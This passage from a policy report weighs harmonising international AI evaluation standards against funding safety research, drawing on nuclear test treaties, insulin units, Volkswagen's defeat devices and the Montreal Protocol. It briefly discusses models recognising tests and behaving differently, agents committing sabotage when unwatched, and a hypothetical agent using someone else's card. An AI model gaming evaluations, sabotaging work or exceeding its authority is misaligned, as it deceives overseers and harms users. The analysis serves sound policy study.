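Lock-in can be a reason to agree early, because the first text often becomes the starting point for later ones. The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, an American set of practices that CAISI describes as preliminary and that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. Singapore based its proposal to ISO on testing tools and guidance it had already developed. In both cases, the institutions that wrote first have shaped what other countries are now discussing.

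A country that waits for better science may therefore find that others have already set the standards. If the early standards include good practices, such as stating what a test is meant to measure and recording every change to the prompts, lock-in will help preserve them.

The same process can preserve a bad metric. The Network warns that automated grading can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily rather than what they want to know. Suppose countries first agreed on multiple-choice tests because those were ready, and then wrote the scores into law. Companies would build their compliance teams around these tests, evaluators would sell them, and officials would have years of past scores to compare. All of this would make it harder to switch to a better test of agents.

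The training-compute threshold in California's and New York's laws is a milder example. It was easy to agree on and check, and both laws still use it even though some frontier models now fall below it.

Countries do less harm by locking in a definition of "incident" or a rule about keeping logs, either of which could remain useful for a decade, than by locking in a list of test questions.

### Review dates and versions

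Countries can limit lock-in by agreeing in advance to reconsider a standard. An invented example shows when this is better than waiting. Suppose that a good measure does one unit of good a year and a bad one does one unit of harm. A measure adopted today has a 60 per cent chance of being good. After two years of research, countries could choose a new one with an 80 per cent chance. Over six years, the expected results are:

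adopt now and never revise: 6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.2

wait two years, then adopt: 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4

If countries instead adopt a measure now and review it after two years, the expected benefit depends on how often the review replaces a bad measure. If it always does, the benefit is about 3.8, well above that of waiting. If it does so only 30 per cent of the time, the benefit is about 2.0, and waiting is better. The two options are equal at 47 per cent.

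The example assumes that research continues until the review, since otherwise there would be nothing better to adopt. A country that moved all its researchers into negotiations would lose most of the benefit of the review date.

Real reviews may fall short of 47 per cent, because companies whose models pass the old test have a reason to defend it, and a body that works by consensus needs wide agreement to change it. One remedy is to let the standard expire unless countries renew it, so that supporters of the old measure have to win agreement to keep it. But a country that disliked the limit could then end it by blocking renewal.

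The time between revisions also matters. ISO normally reviews a technical specification within three years. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that even one year was too long for the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence for policymakers, which is why they added shorter updates between the annual editions. A standard is harder to update than a report because a new version can change which products are legal.

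Under a versioned standard, countries would keep the definitions, reporting rules and scoring methods stable, and a smaller technical group would replace the tasks every few months under a new version number. To keep scores comparable, testers could link the old and new versions as Epoch AI links the benchmarks in its index. They would need to run several models on both versions, because a single model might happen to be unusually good at the new tasks.

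This would still leave some difficult problems. If one country adopted version 4 while another stayed on version 3, the same model might be legal in only one of them. Somebody would also have to decide whether a pass mark of 60 on version 3 should become 60 or 45 on version 4, which could reopen the whole negotiation. New questions also would not fix a standard that measured the wrong property from the start.

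### Whether AI shortens research more than diplomacy

AI may speed up research more than it speeds up negotiations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, although it remains much worse at choosing goals. In diplomacy, AI can translate drafts, compare test logs and find contradictions between two countries' rules, but it can't make a government trust a rival or vote on the government's behalf.

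Suppose that a research programme and an international standard would each take 36 months without AI. AI makes some of the work five times as fast, and this covers 70 per cent of the research but only 20 per cent of the negotiation:

research: 36 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 5) ≈ 16 months

agreement: 36 × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5) ≈ 30 months

If AI did its part instantly, the work left to people would still take about 11 months for the research and about 29 for the agreement. The percentages are guesses, but their order seems plausible.

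This does not settle which activity should have priority. If the two can proceed at the same time, agreement becomes the slower one, so there is more reason to start it early. If countries need the research results before they can agree, the whole process shortens from 72 months to 46, and agreement takes almost two-thirds of those 46 months. But AI also makes each researcher more productive, which is a reason to put more people into research.

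Safety research may speed up less than this calculation assumes. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, while one of the main difficulties in alignment is deciding what to test. thezvi notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI doubled the pace of progress in capability but made safety research only 50 per cent faster, companies would make in one year the capability progress that used to take two years, and the safety progress that used to take 18 months. Safety research would fall six months further behind each year, even though it was moving faster than before.

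## What earlier measurement agreements show

Countries have had to agree on how to measure dangerous things before. Four cases give some evidence about the order in which measurement, agreement and research can come: limits on nuclear tests, the strength of insulin, the exhaust from cars, and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It helps to ask the same questions of each:

- Did the measure, the agreement or the underlying science come first?
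- What did it cost to have no common measure?
- How did people game or revise the measure?

### A nuclear limit without an agreed measure

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred both countries from underground nuclear tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb's. The treaty is the closest precedent for a capability threshold in AI, because the leaders set the limit before they had agreed how to check it. The text, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), relies on each country to monitor the other with its own "national technical means" and specifies no method for estimating yield.

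The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), monitors could have checked compliance with any of the three limits, and 150 was probably chosen because it hardly restricted the American weapons programme.

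Seismic stations all over the world can detect an explosion of that size. The hard part is turning the seismic waves into a yield. Analysts average the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then apply a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

American analysts had worked out A and B from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion under an Alaskan island.

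The correction makes a big difference. Suppose B is 0.8 (the real American value was secret) and the Soviet site adds 0.35 to the magnitude. A 150-kiloton test would then look like one of about 410 kilotons with no correction, and about 250 with half the proper correction.

When the limit on the size of nuclear tests took effect in 1976, US Air Force monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Their scientific panel accepted a year later that the figures needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. The United States used roughly that half correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, this is why the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990.

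Some critics objected to any correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had changed the calculation to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, so that apparent violations now counted as compliance.

The evidence favours the larger correction. A congressional research office found, in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might appear to exceed 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many of those did too. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries sometimes tested right up to the limit. (Gregory van der Vink directed that study, so it is not independent of his later article. But Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had also concluded that the Soviet tests were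 consistent with the limit.)

Officials also gave Congress a misleading account of the random error. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials presented this as room for the Soviet Union to test at 300 kilotons, although a test of that size had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. By the same arithmetic, a 200-kiloton test had about a one in five chance of measuring 150 or below, and the chance of three in a row doing so was less than 1 per cent.

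As a partial remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, so that analysts could calibrate their formula. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and some senators did not want to ratify a treaty they thought nobody could verify. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that some of the delay was deliberate and that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the doubts about measurement. Both favoured such a ban, but they also quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some in the government welcomed the time spent on verification because it delayed tighter limits.

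### Two methods at one explosion

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one nuclear explosion at each other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side planned to demonstrate its preferred method (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviets favoured seismic measurement, and the Americans favoured CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives an estimate of the yield.

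The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. That day, the White House called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX then gave a reading of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American bomb, which appeared to exceed the limit, while the Soviet seismic method gave 140. American officials said that the test had been within the limit, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 per cent. After the second explosion, at the Soviet site on 14 September, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

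The new verification rules, which FAS dates to June 1990, include both methods, with seismic monitoring of every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification, though the end of the Cold War must have helped.

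People who want an early AI agreement can take some encouragement from this. Both countries seem to have kept to the limit for 14 years before they shared a way to check it. The treaty also prompted research. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) write that it focused attention on estimating the size of explosions, and that much progress followed. By the 1980s the main obstacle to a better measure was lack of access to the other side's data, which seismologists needed negotiators to obtain.

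But the limit was loose, and both countries had prepared for it. It took effect nearly two years after they signed the treaty, and the United States used that time to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit. If governments announced a limit on AI models long before it took effect, companies would have a similar reason to train their largest models first.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a way to tighten limits on nuclear tests as measurement improved. A new treaty could start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which monitors could already check with confidence, and set up a network designed to monitor explosions down to 1 or 2 kilotons. The two countries would then lower the limit as they learned what the network could do.

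### A unit for insulin

Insulin shows more clearly that some research must come before a standard. On 11 January 1922 doctors in Toronto gave a 14-year-old boy with severe diabetes an extract of animal pancreas. His blood sugar fell only from 440 to 320 milligrams per decilitre, and he developed an abscess. Twelve days later they gave him a purer extract made by the biochemist James Collip, and his blood sugar fell from 520 to 120. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, a history of the discovery, reports these figures and describes how later batches lost strength when the researchers tried to make more.

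Without a common measure, a doctor could not know how much insulin was in a dose. Too little left the patient ill, and too much could cause convulsions, coma or death. *L'invention de l'insuline, entre physiologie, clinique et industrie pharmaceutique* (Sinding, 2001) describes patients who had to adjust their doses from batch to batch.

Researchers could not weigh the insulin in an extract because nobody knew what insulin was, so they measured its effect on rabbits. They first defined a unit by the fall in a rabbit's blood sugar, then for some months by whether the rabbit had convulsions. Rabbits varied too much for this to work well, so the researchers required each animal to weigh 2 kilograms and go without food for 24 hours. They eventually returned to blood sugar and measured it one, three and five hours after the injection. The research director of Eli Lilly, the American company that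 made much of the early insulin, said this work used more than 100,000 rabbits in six months.

The size of the insulin unit also changed. In December 1922 the University of Toronto's insulin committee adopted a unit about one-fifth the size of its original one, so that doctors would not have to prescribe fractions. In July 1923 an international meeting in Edinburgh set the clinical unit at one-third of the larger, physiological unit. If the larger unit was the same in both decisions, ten units under the 1923 definition contained about two-thirds more insulin than ten units under the 1922 definition.

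The meeting also adopted a proposal from the British scientist Henry Dale that a London laboratory prepare a stable insulin powder for other countries to compare with their own products. Paul Ehrlich had used the same approach for diphtheria antitoxin after a batch made in England proved too weak, according to *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases*. Five laboratories tested the insulin powder and got between 8.4 and 8.8 units per milligram. The Toronto committee rounded this down to 8 to keep the sums simple, and an international conference in Geneva accepted the figure in 1925.

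Dale compared the powder to a currency. Laboratories could keep their own methods if they expressed their results in the common unit, and for decades some continued to test with mice and others with rabbits. The unit outlasted the powder, and *Evolution of insulin therapy* gives its modern equivalent as 34.7 micrograms of pure human insulin. One unit of the 1925 powder weighed 125 micrograms, so the first international standard was a little over a quarter as strong, by weight, as pure insulin.

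AI institutes could similarly test the same reference model alongside every new one, each using its own tools, and report the difference in scores. An institute with a weak procedure would tend to get low scores for both models, so some of its error would cancel out. This would work less well than it did for insulin, which lowers blood sugar in the same way whoever makes it. AI models can differ in kind, and a procedure that brings out everything an old model can do may miss much of what a new one can do.

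The insulin researchers needed a working test before anyone could agree on a unit, but not a full theory. Frederick Sanger worked out the structure of insulin only in the 1950s, three decades after the Geneva conference. So the case supports doing research first only until a test works. Toronto's patents also helped, because they let it decide who made insulin. In Britain it passed this power to the Medical Research Council, which chose the manufacturers and watched them closely.

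### A common test that cars could recognise

For many years European regulators measured car emissions with a laboratory test, later known as the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, accelerating gently and reaching 120 kilometres an hour only briefly. The urban part dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster part in the early 1990s. Every manufacturer used the same test, and countries accepted each other's approvals.

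Yet the test results matched real driving less and less. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official figures with drivers' records and found that new cars emitted about 9 per cent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42 per cent more by 2015. Much of the growth in this gap came from legal tactics, such as choosing tyres that rolled easily or starting the test with a fully charged battery. The test was already thoroughly harmonised, but it was still subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

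Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

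The official American laboratory test, which differed from the European one, did not detect it either. The ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that one of the two Volkswagens had exceeded the American limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the truth only after American regulators refused to approve its diesels for the following year, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the matter public on 18 September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

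Regulators should not have been surprised, because seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled with the American government over similar devices in 1998. Even so, laboratory tests remained the main check on cars.

In September 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests and a more realistic laboratory test for new car models. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for error in the portable equipment. The gap between laboratory and road emissions of carbon dioxide has narrowed but not closed. It was about a fifth for cars first registered in 2021, according to the European Commission.

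Here the science of the pollutants, the test and the legal limits were all well established, and the harm came from relying on a poor common measure. A second laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same reassuring result. The researchers found the problem by using a different kind of test, which the car could not detect.

### An index for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Some of these chemicals do more damage than others, so in the early 1980s scientists developed an index of ozone-depleting potential. A chemical's score is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of it divided by the loss caused by a kilogram of CFC-11, so CFC-11 scores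 1.

The Protocol used this index to add different chemicals together. CFC-113 has a value of 0.8, so a country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 had a total of:

(100 × 1) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes

A country could choose which CFCs to cut, provided its total fell. Without a shared index, negotiators would probably have had to bargain over each chemical separately.

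Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while researchers were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The index of how much each chemical depletes ozone was also unfinished, and the original table listed the value for halon-2402 as "to be determined". The treaty required experts to review the evidence at least every four years from 1990, and a large majority of members could then tighten the limits for everyone without a new treaty.

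Governments used this power quickly. In 1987 they had agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

They have been much slower to revise the index. For the fire-extinguishing chemical halon-1301, the treaty still uses a value of 10, although later scientific assessments put it at about 15 or more. The outdated value hardly affects a country that has stopped production altogether. But an AI agreement that let companies trade one kind of capability for another would depend much more on up-to-date weights.

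Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, so a producer could cheat by leaving some of it out. In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, after production should have stopped. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The cheating was discovered because anyone with the right instruments could measure the chemical in the air. An AI model that a company uses only internally leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure.

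### Comparing the cases

| | What came first | Cost of having no accepted measure | Gaming and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Basic seismology, then the limit, then agreed methods for checking it | A decade of accusations and 16 years to ratification | Large tests before the limit began; new rules in 1990 |
| Insulin | A test on rabbits, then the unit, then the chemistry | Doses of uncertain strength | Little sign of gaming; early changes to the unit |
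| Car exhaust | The science, then a test and legal limits together | Not the main problem, since the common test itself misled | Favourable test conditions and defeat devices; road tests from 2017 |
| Ozone | The theory, then the index, then the treaty | Hard to tell, because an index existed from the start | Hidden production; limits revised quickly, the index slowly |

In each case people could already measure something useful before they agreed on a rule. Even with the nuclear treaty, both sides could detect large explosions and roughly estimate their yield. A treaty on alignment, by contrast, would today have to set a limit on something that nobody can measure at all. People also kept improving the measure or the limits after each of the earlier agreements.

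These four cases do not represent all attempts at agreement. They are famous partly because each produced a measure that governments used. Many failed attempts leave little for historians to study. An exception is the effort to add inspections to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Choosing cases with a common measure also leaves out those where nobody needed one, such as the United States' ban on most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

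The cases also do not directly test whether measurement should take priority over technical work. Researchers in Toronto did not have to choose between purifying insulin and measuring it, because they needed the rabbit test to tell whether a new purification method had worked. The histories show that a measure can be valuable, but not that one more researcher would have done more good working on the measure than on the product.

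### Where AI differs

Both sides in the nuclear dispute knew what a kiloton was. They disagreed only about how to infer yield from seismic waves, and a test of known yield could settle that. AI testers often lack both an agreed definition and a known case to calibrate against. They could create a known case by deliberately training a model to hide a particular fault and checking whether their test found it, but this would show only that the test could find the faults they had thought to create.

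An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that did not arise with rock or rabbits. It did arise with Volkswagen's cars, but only because engineers had written software for the purpose, and investigators could eventually find the code and the people responsible. An AI model might develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, without anybody intending it. The remedy for cars was to test them on ordinary roads, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to observe models in real use. That is harder when the concern is a rare but catastrophic action, because testers cannot wait for it to happen.

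AI also changes faster. The insulin unit was the quickest of these agreements to follow a new discovery, and it took about three years from the first successful injection to the Geneva conference. Insulin became purer between 1922 and 1925 but did the same thing. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model at the frontier when three years of such work began would be about 42 points behind the frontier when the work ended.

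Some scholars think these differences make it misleading to compare AI evaluations with standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that evaluators in other fields check whether a product meets a standard people have already agreed on. In AI, the test often comes first and then takes the place of the standard. A company can write a test of "safety", pass it, and gain some of the authority of a standards body without consulting anyone outside the company. It can also choose the tests that suit it, because nobody has agreed which ones are appropriate.

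In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Dario Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes but said that the science of testing it was in its infancy. On one reading, the comparison makes testing look like the natural way to govern AI, while the immaturity of the tests becomes a reason to delay regulation and fund more technical research. This reading may be unfair to Amodei, who has since asked Congress for mandatory waiting periods, but the same argument would be convenient for any company that wanted to avoid rules.

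Insulin complicates their point about order, because there too the test came before the standard, and could hardly have come after it. The unit gained its authority later, when five laboratories checked the powder and an international conference accepted the result. A company's AI test could in principle go through the same process. Abdu and Jacobs would want more, including the involvement of experts in the particular harm and people the system affects, because defining "fairness" involves political choices that defining "blood sugar" does not. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem by itself.

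Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, agrees that AI standards raise wider social questions than the design of a chip or mechanical part does, but he has more confidence in the existing standards bodies. He finds that they filter out most weak proposals and reports that people who have worked with Chinese delegates often found them constructive. He also wants these bodies to hear from more people outside industry.

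Kerry, however, says the main test of a standard's quality is whether the market adopts it. This works reasonably well for a plug or a file format, because a bad one soon frustrates its users. But manufacturers used the old European driving cycle for decades, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in its adoption.

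## The view that the choice is false

Some people think that governments and AI companies don't have to choose between safety research and harmonisation. OpenAI, for example, writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that national testing capacity and international cooperation "should reinforce one another".

People can defend this view with three independent arguments: that the science of evaluation is itself safety research, that standards work and safety research use different people and money, and that some parts of a common measure are ready for agreement while others need research.

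### Is evaluation a kind of safety research?

Several institutions already treat the choice as false. The AI Security Institute in London tests models for hacking skill and autonomy and also studies alignment and control. Its Alignment Project funds 60 alignment projects from a total of £27 million. The Canadian AI Safety Institute tests models jointly with other countries and also pays outside experts for safety research. When Anthropic calculated how much of its computing power went to safety, it counted evaluation together with alignment and interpretability.

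Testing can also make models safer directly. OpenAI says that work by the British and American institutes on dangerous abilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to improvements in its systems.

However, inventing a measure and negotiating its adoption are different jobs, and only the second is harmonisation. Suppose a researcher in London builds a test of whether an AI agent will sabotage a program when it thinks nobody is watching, and checks the test on models that colleagues have trained to commit sabotage. The work would be worthwhile even if no other country ever used the test. If ten countries later spend a year agreeing to adopt it, they may benefit greatly, but the agreement itself will not teach them anything new about sabotage.

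Some work is harder to classify. If an institute in Tokyo repeats the London test and gets a different result, the two teams may discover a fault, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did with their mathematics test in 2024. Repeating an experiment is ordinary science, and in this case it needs a foreign partner, but the partner can run the test without its government adopting it.

The questions the Network left open after its San Diego meeting divide in a similar way. Researchers can find out by experiment how best to test a whole AI system, but how flexible a report template should be depends on what the users of the reports want. Deciding which details to share takes both kinds of work. Researchers can estimate how much a leak would weaken a test, but governments have to decide how far they trust each other.

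The overlap argument therefore justifies spending safety money on better tests, but not on negotiations. If an institute moves five people from interpretability to designing tests, they are still doing safety research, which they would not be if it sent them to a drafting committee. The difference matters because good tests are in short supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index report*, an annual survey of the field, finds that AI testing is becoming more ambitious but its results are getting harder to rely on.

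### Do they use the same resources?

If diplomats negotiate while researchers do research, harmonisation takes nothing away from safety research. The toy model earlier in this report, which divided ten units of effort between the two, would not apply, because nobody could move a unit from one to the other.

This argument applies well to computing power. The news site Infobae reports that Anthropic devoted 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Negotiations over standards need almost no computing power, so they do not explain why this share is low. Moving one percentage point of the total from other research and development to safety would give safety researchers about 17 per cent more computing power and everyone else about 1 per cent less.

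The 6 per cent figure is a poor measure of Anthropic's total safety effort. The company points out that safety research may need less computing power than training frontier models, and safety accounted for 12 per cent of the work that AI agents helped with. The figure is also hard to compare with other companies'. A company that counted training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests as safety work would report a higher share than one that counted it as product development.

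Public money is less plentiful, but governments can increase it. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent, enough to expand both research and joint testing.

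The American centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is worth 20 times as much, at $200 million a year. Congress could reduce this gap. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

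There is little reason to think that harmonisation must take money or computing power away from safety research. But a government can't produce experienced evaluators as quickly as it can raise a budget.

### Where the competition is real

On 30 November the British government gave the AI Security Institute several jobs. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will offer its expertise to other countries, evaluate models for AI companies, and publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Diplomats can negotiate the text of the Manchester Compact, but they need people who have run the tests to tell them whether two procedures would give similar results, and the institute needs the same people for its research.

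The institute's staff are already under strain. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, several have taken sick leave because of stress, which employees linked partly to a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models. Many researchers in the field are resigning. More money will help eventually, but experienced staff have to train recruits, so the institute may at first have less time for both research and joint testing.

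Standards meetings take time too. OpenAI lists nine standards bodies and similar groups to which it contributes. If each took one day of an engineer's time a week, the work would occupy nearly two full-time engineers. That would be a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, but almost a fifth of the staff at an institute with ten specialists.

Access to unreleased models is also limited. The big AI companies can restrict what outside evaluators see, or not use them at all, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Suppose an institute has a new model for ten days before its release. If the staff spend three days running an ally's tests to see whether the scores match, they have seven left to look for failures nobody has seen before. They could compare scores after the release, but the results would come too late to influence the release.

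Political attention can also be scarce. The American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. With such a small budget, the centre will struggle to replace them, whether for testing models or for talks with other countries. President Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing in September that AI needed only a strong and smart president, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports. American officials who get only one hearing at the White House may have to choose between asking for a research budget and asking for permission to negotiate.

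In Britain, by contrast, attention to common standards seems to have helped safety research. When Burnham called for an international agreement, he also publicised a letter from the AI Security Institute about the weaknesses of current safety techniques. A campaign for common standards can give ministers a reason to fund research, particularly if it shows them how little current tests can establish.

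### Which parts are ready for agreement

The third argument for doing both is that some parts of a common measure are ready before others, so countries could agree on those now while researchers work on the rest.

| Part | What countries could agree on now | What they need from research | Risk of agreeing too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Definitions, a severity scale and deadlines | Little to begin with; later, better ways to detect incidents | A narrow definition leaves out near misses |
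| Test settings and logs | What every test report must contain | How much of a test evaluators can publish without spoiling it | Reports reveal dangerous details or help developers game the test |
| Elicitation | A minimum effort and a record of every change | How much effort is enough | Fixed prompts underrate new models |
| Capability indices | A provisional index for following trends | Harder tests, especially of agents | Laws depend on an outdated index |
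| Thresholds | What happens when a model crosses one | Tests that still work near the threshold | The limit is arbitrary or easy to evade |
| Alignment measures | Vocabulary and the exchange of test methods | A test that models can't pass just by recognising it | Dangerous models receive certificates |

Incident reporting needs the least research, but governments still have domestic work to do on it. The Government of Canada (2026) consulted the public until 23 September on how to improve transparency about AI, including how to track serious incidents.

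A common reporting rule could also penalise the more careful company. Suppose one company monitors its agents closely and reports 20 incidents a year, while another barely monitors its agents and reports two. If regulators treat the first company as more dangerous, both will have a reason to monitor less. Countries could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report how much of their agents' activity they monitor.

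Evaluators are close to agreement on what a test report should contain. OpenAI wants reports to disclose:

- the system tested;
- its tools and the software that runs the test;
- the elicitation methods;
- the resources available;
- the checks on the results.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 paper for the Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, has a similar list that also includes the purpose of the test, the uncertainty of the result and any conflict of interest.

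In the paper's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a second model that answers 87 may be no better. If the errors in the two scores are independent, each model would have to answer about 600 questions for a 4-point gap to be statistically significant. A minister who saw only the two scores might call the second model more capable. Requiring every report to include the interval would prevent this mistake, even if countries never agreed on which questions to use.

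Secrecy is harder to agree on. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments, and for the developer. The public might learn that testers got past a safeguard, while the developer would learn exactly how. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a similar approach for the Network, in which the British and American institutes would share some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

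Developers can use a test's published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian paper recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions rather than just a few. It also warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming or limit innovation, which is a reason to standardise the contents of a report before the test itself.

Elicitation is only partly ready to be standardised. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to record any changes they make during a test, why they made them, and how the changes affected the result. Countries could also set a minimum effort, such as a number of attempts or an amount of computing time. They shouldn't set a maximum, because a new model may need methods that nobody has thought of yet.

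One compromise is to report two scores. Each institute would test the model once with common settings, so that other countries could compare the results, and once with whatever methods worked best, to judge how dangerous the model might be. This would cost more, and the Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Researchers could help by measuring how much effort it takes before a model's score stops rising.

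Countries could adopt a capability index now to follow trends, provided they expected to revise it. The main gap is in testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task like booking a flight. Earlier methods check only whether the final booking is correct. If an agent bought the wrong ticket and then used somebody else's card to replace it, an index based on final results would count the task as a success.

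A threshold can be unclear when officials write it before they have a way to measure it. The American framework for testing models before release reportedly covers those with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks". Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* objects that neither term has a clear definition, so developers still can't predict which models the government will want to test.

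A clearer threshold also fails if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. If ten countries had adopted the same threshold, they would have had the same difficulty telling whether the model had crossed it.

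They can still agree on what a developer should do after crossing a threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that companies should then move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want the government to prepare for this now and speed up research on technology that lets rivals verify an agreement. This is a practical example of working on measurement standards and safety research at the same time.

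Measures of alignment are the least ready to be harmonised. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Countries can share methods for testing alignment, but they have no good basis for a common pass mark.

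Companies have figures that look like measures of alignment, but these also depend on how each company monitors its agents. Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000. If another company's monitors blocked one in 5,000, its agents might be behaving worse, or its monitors might be stricter or better at noticing misconduct. Companies could usefully publish such figures now, along with what the monitors cover and how quickly they react, but a regulator shouldn't rank models by them.

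Harmonising standards one part at a time removes much of the conflict with safety research, because officials and lawyers can do most of the work on incident reporting. But every part from elicitation onwards needs evaluation specialists. Easy agreements could also use up political attention. A leader who has signed a deal on incident reports may tell voters that the problem is under control, even though the deal restricts no models. But the reports might also reveal enough trouble to create demand for stricter rules.

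### Ten specialists

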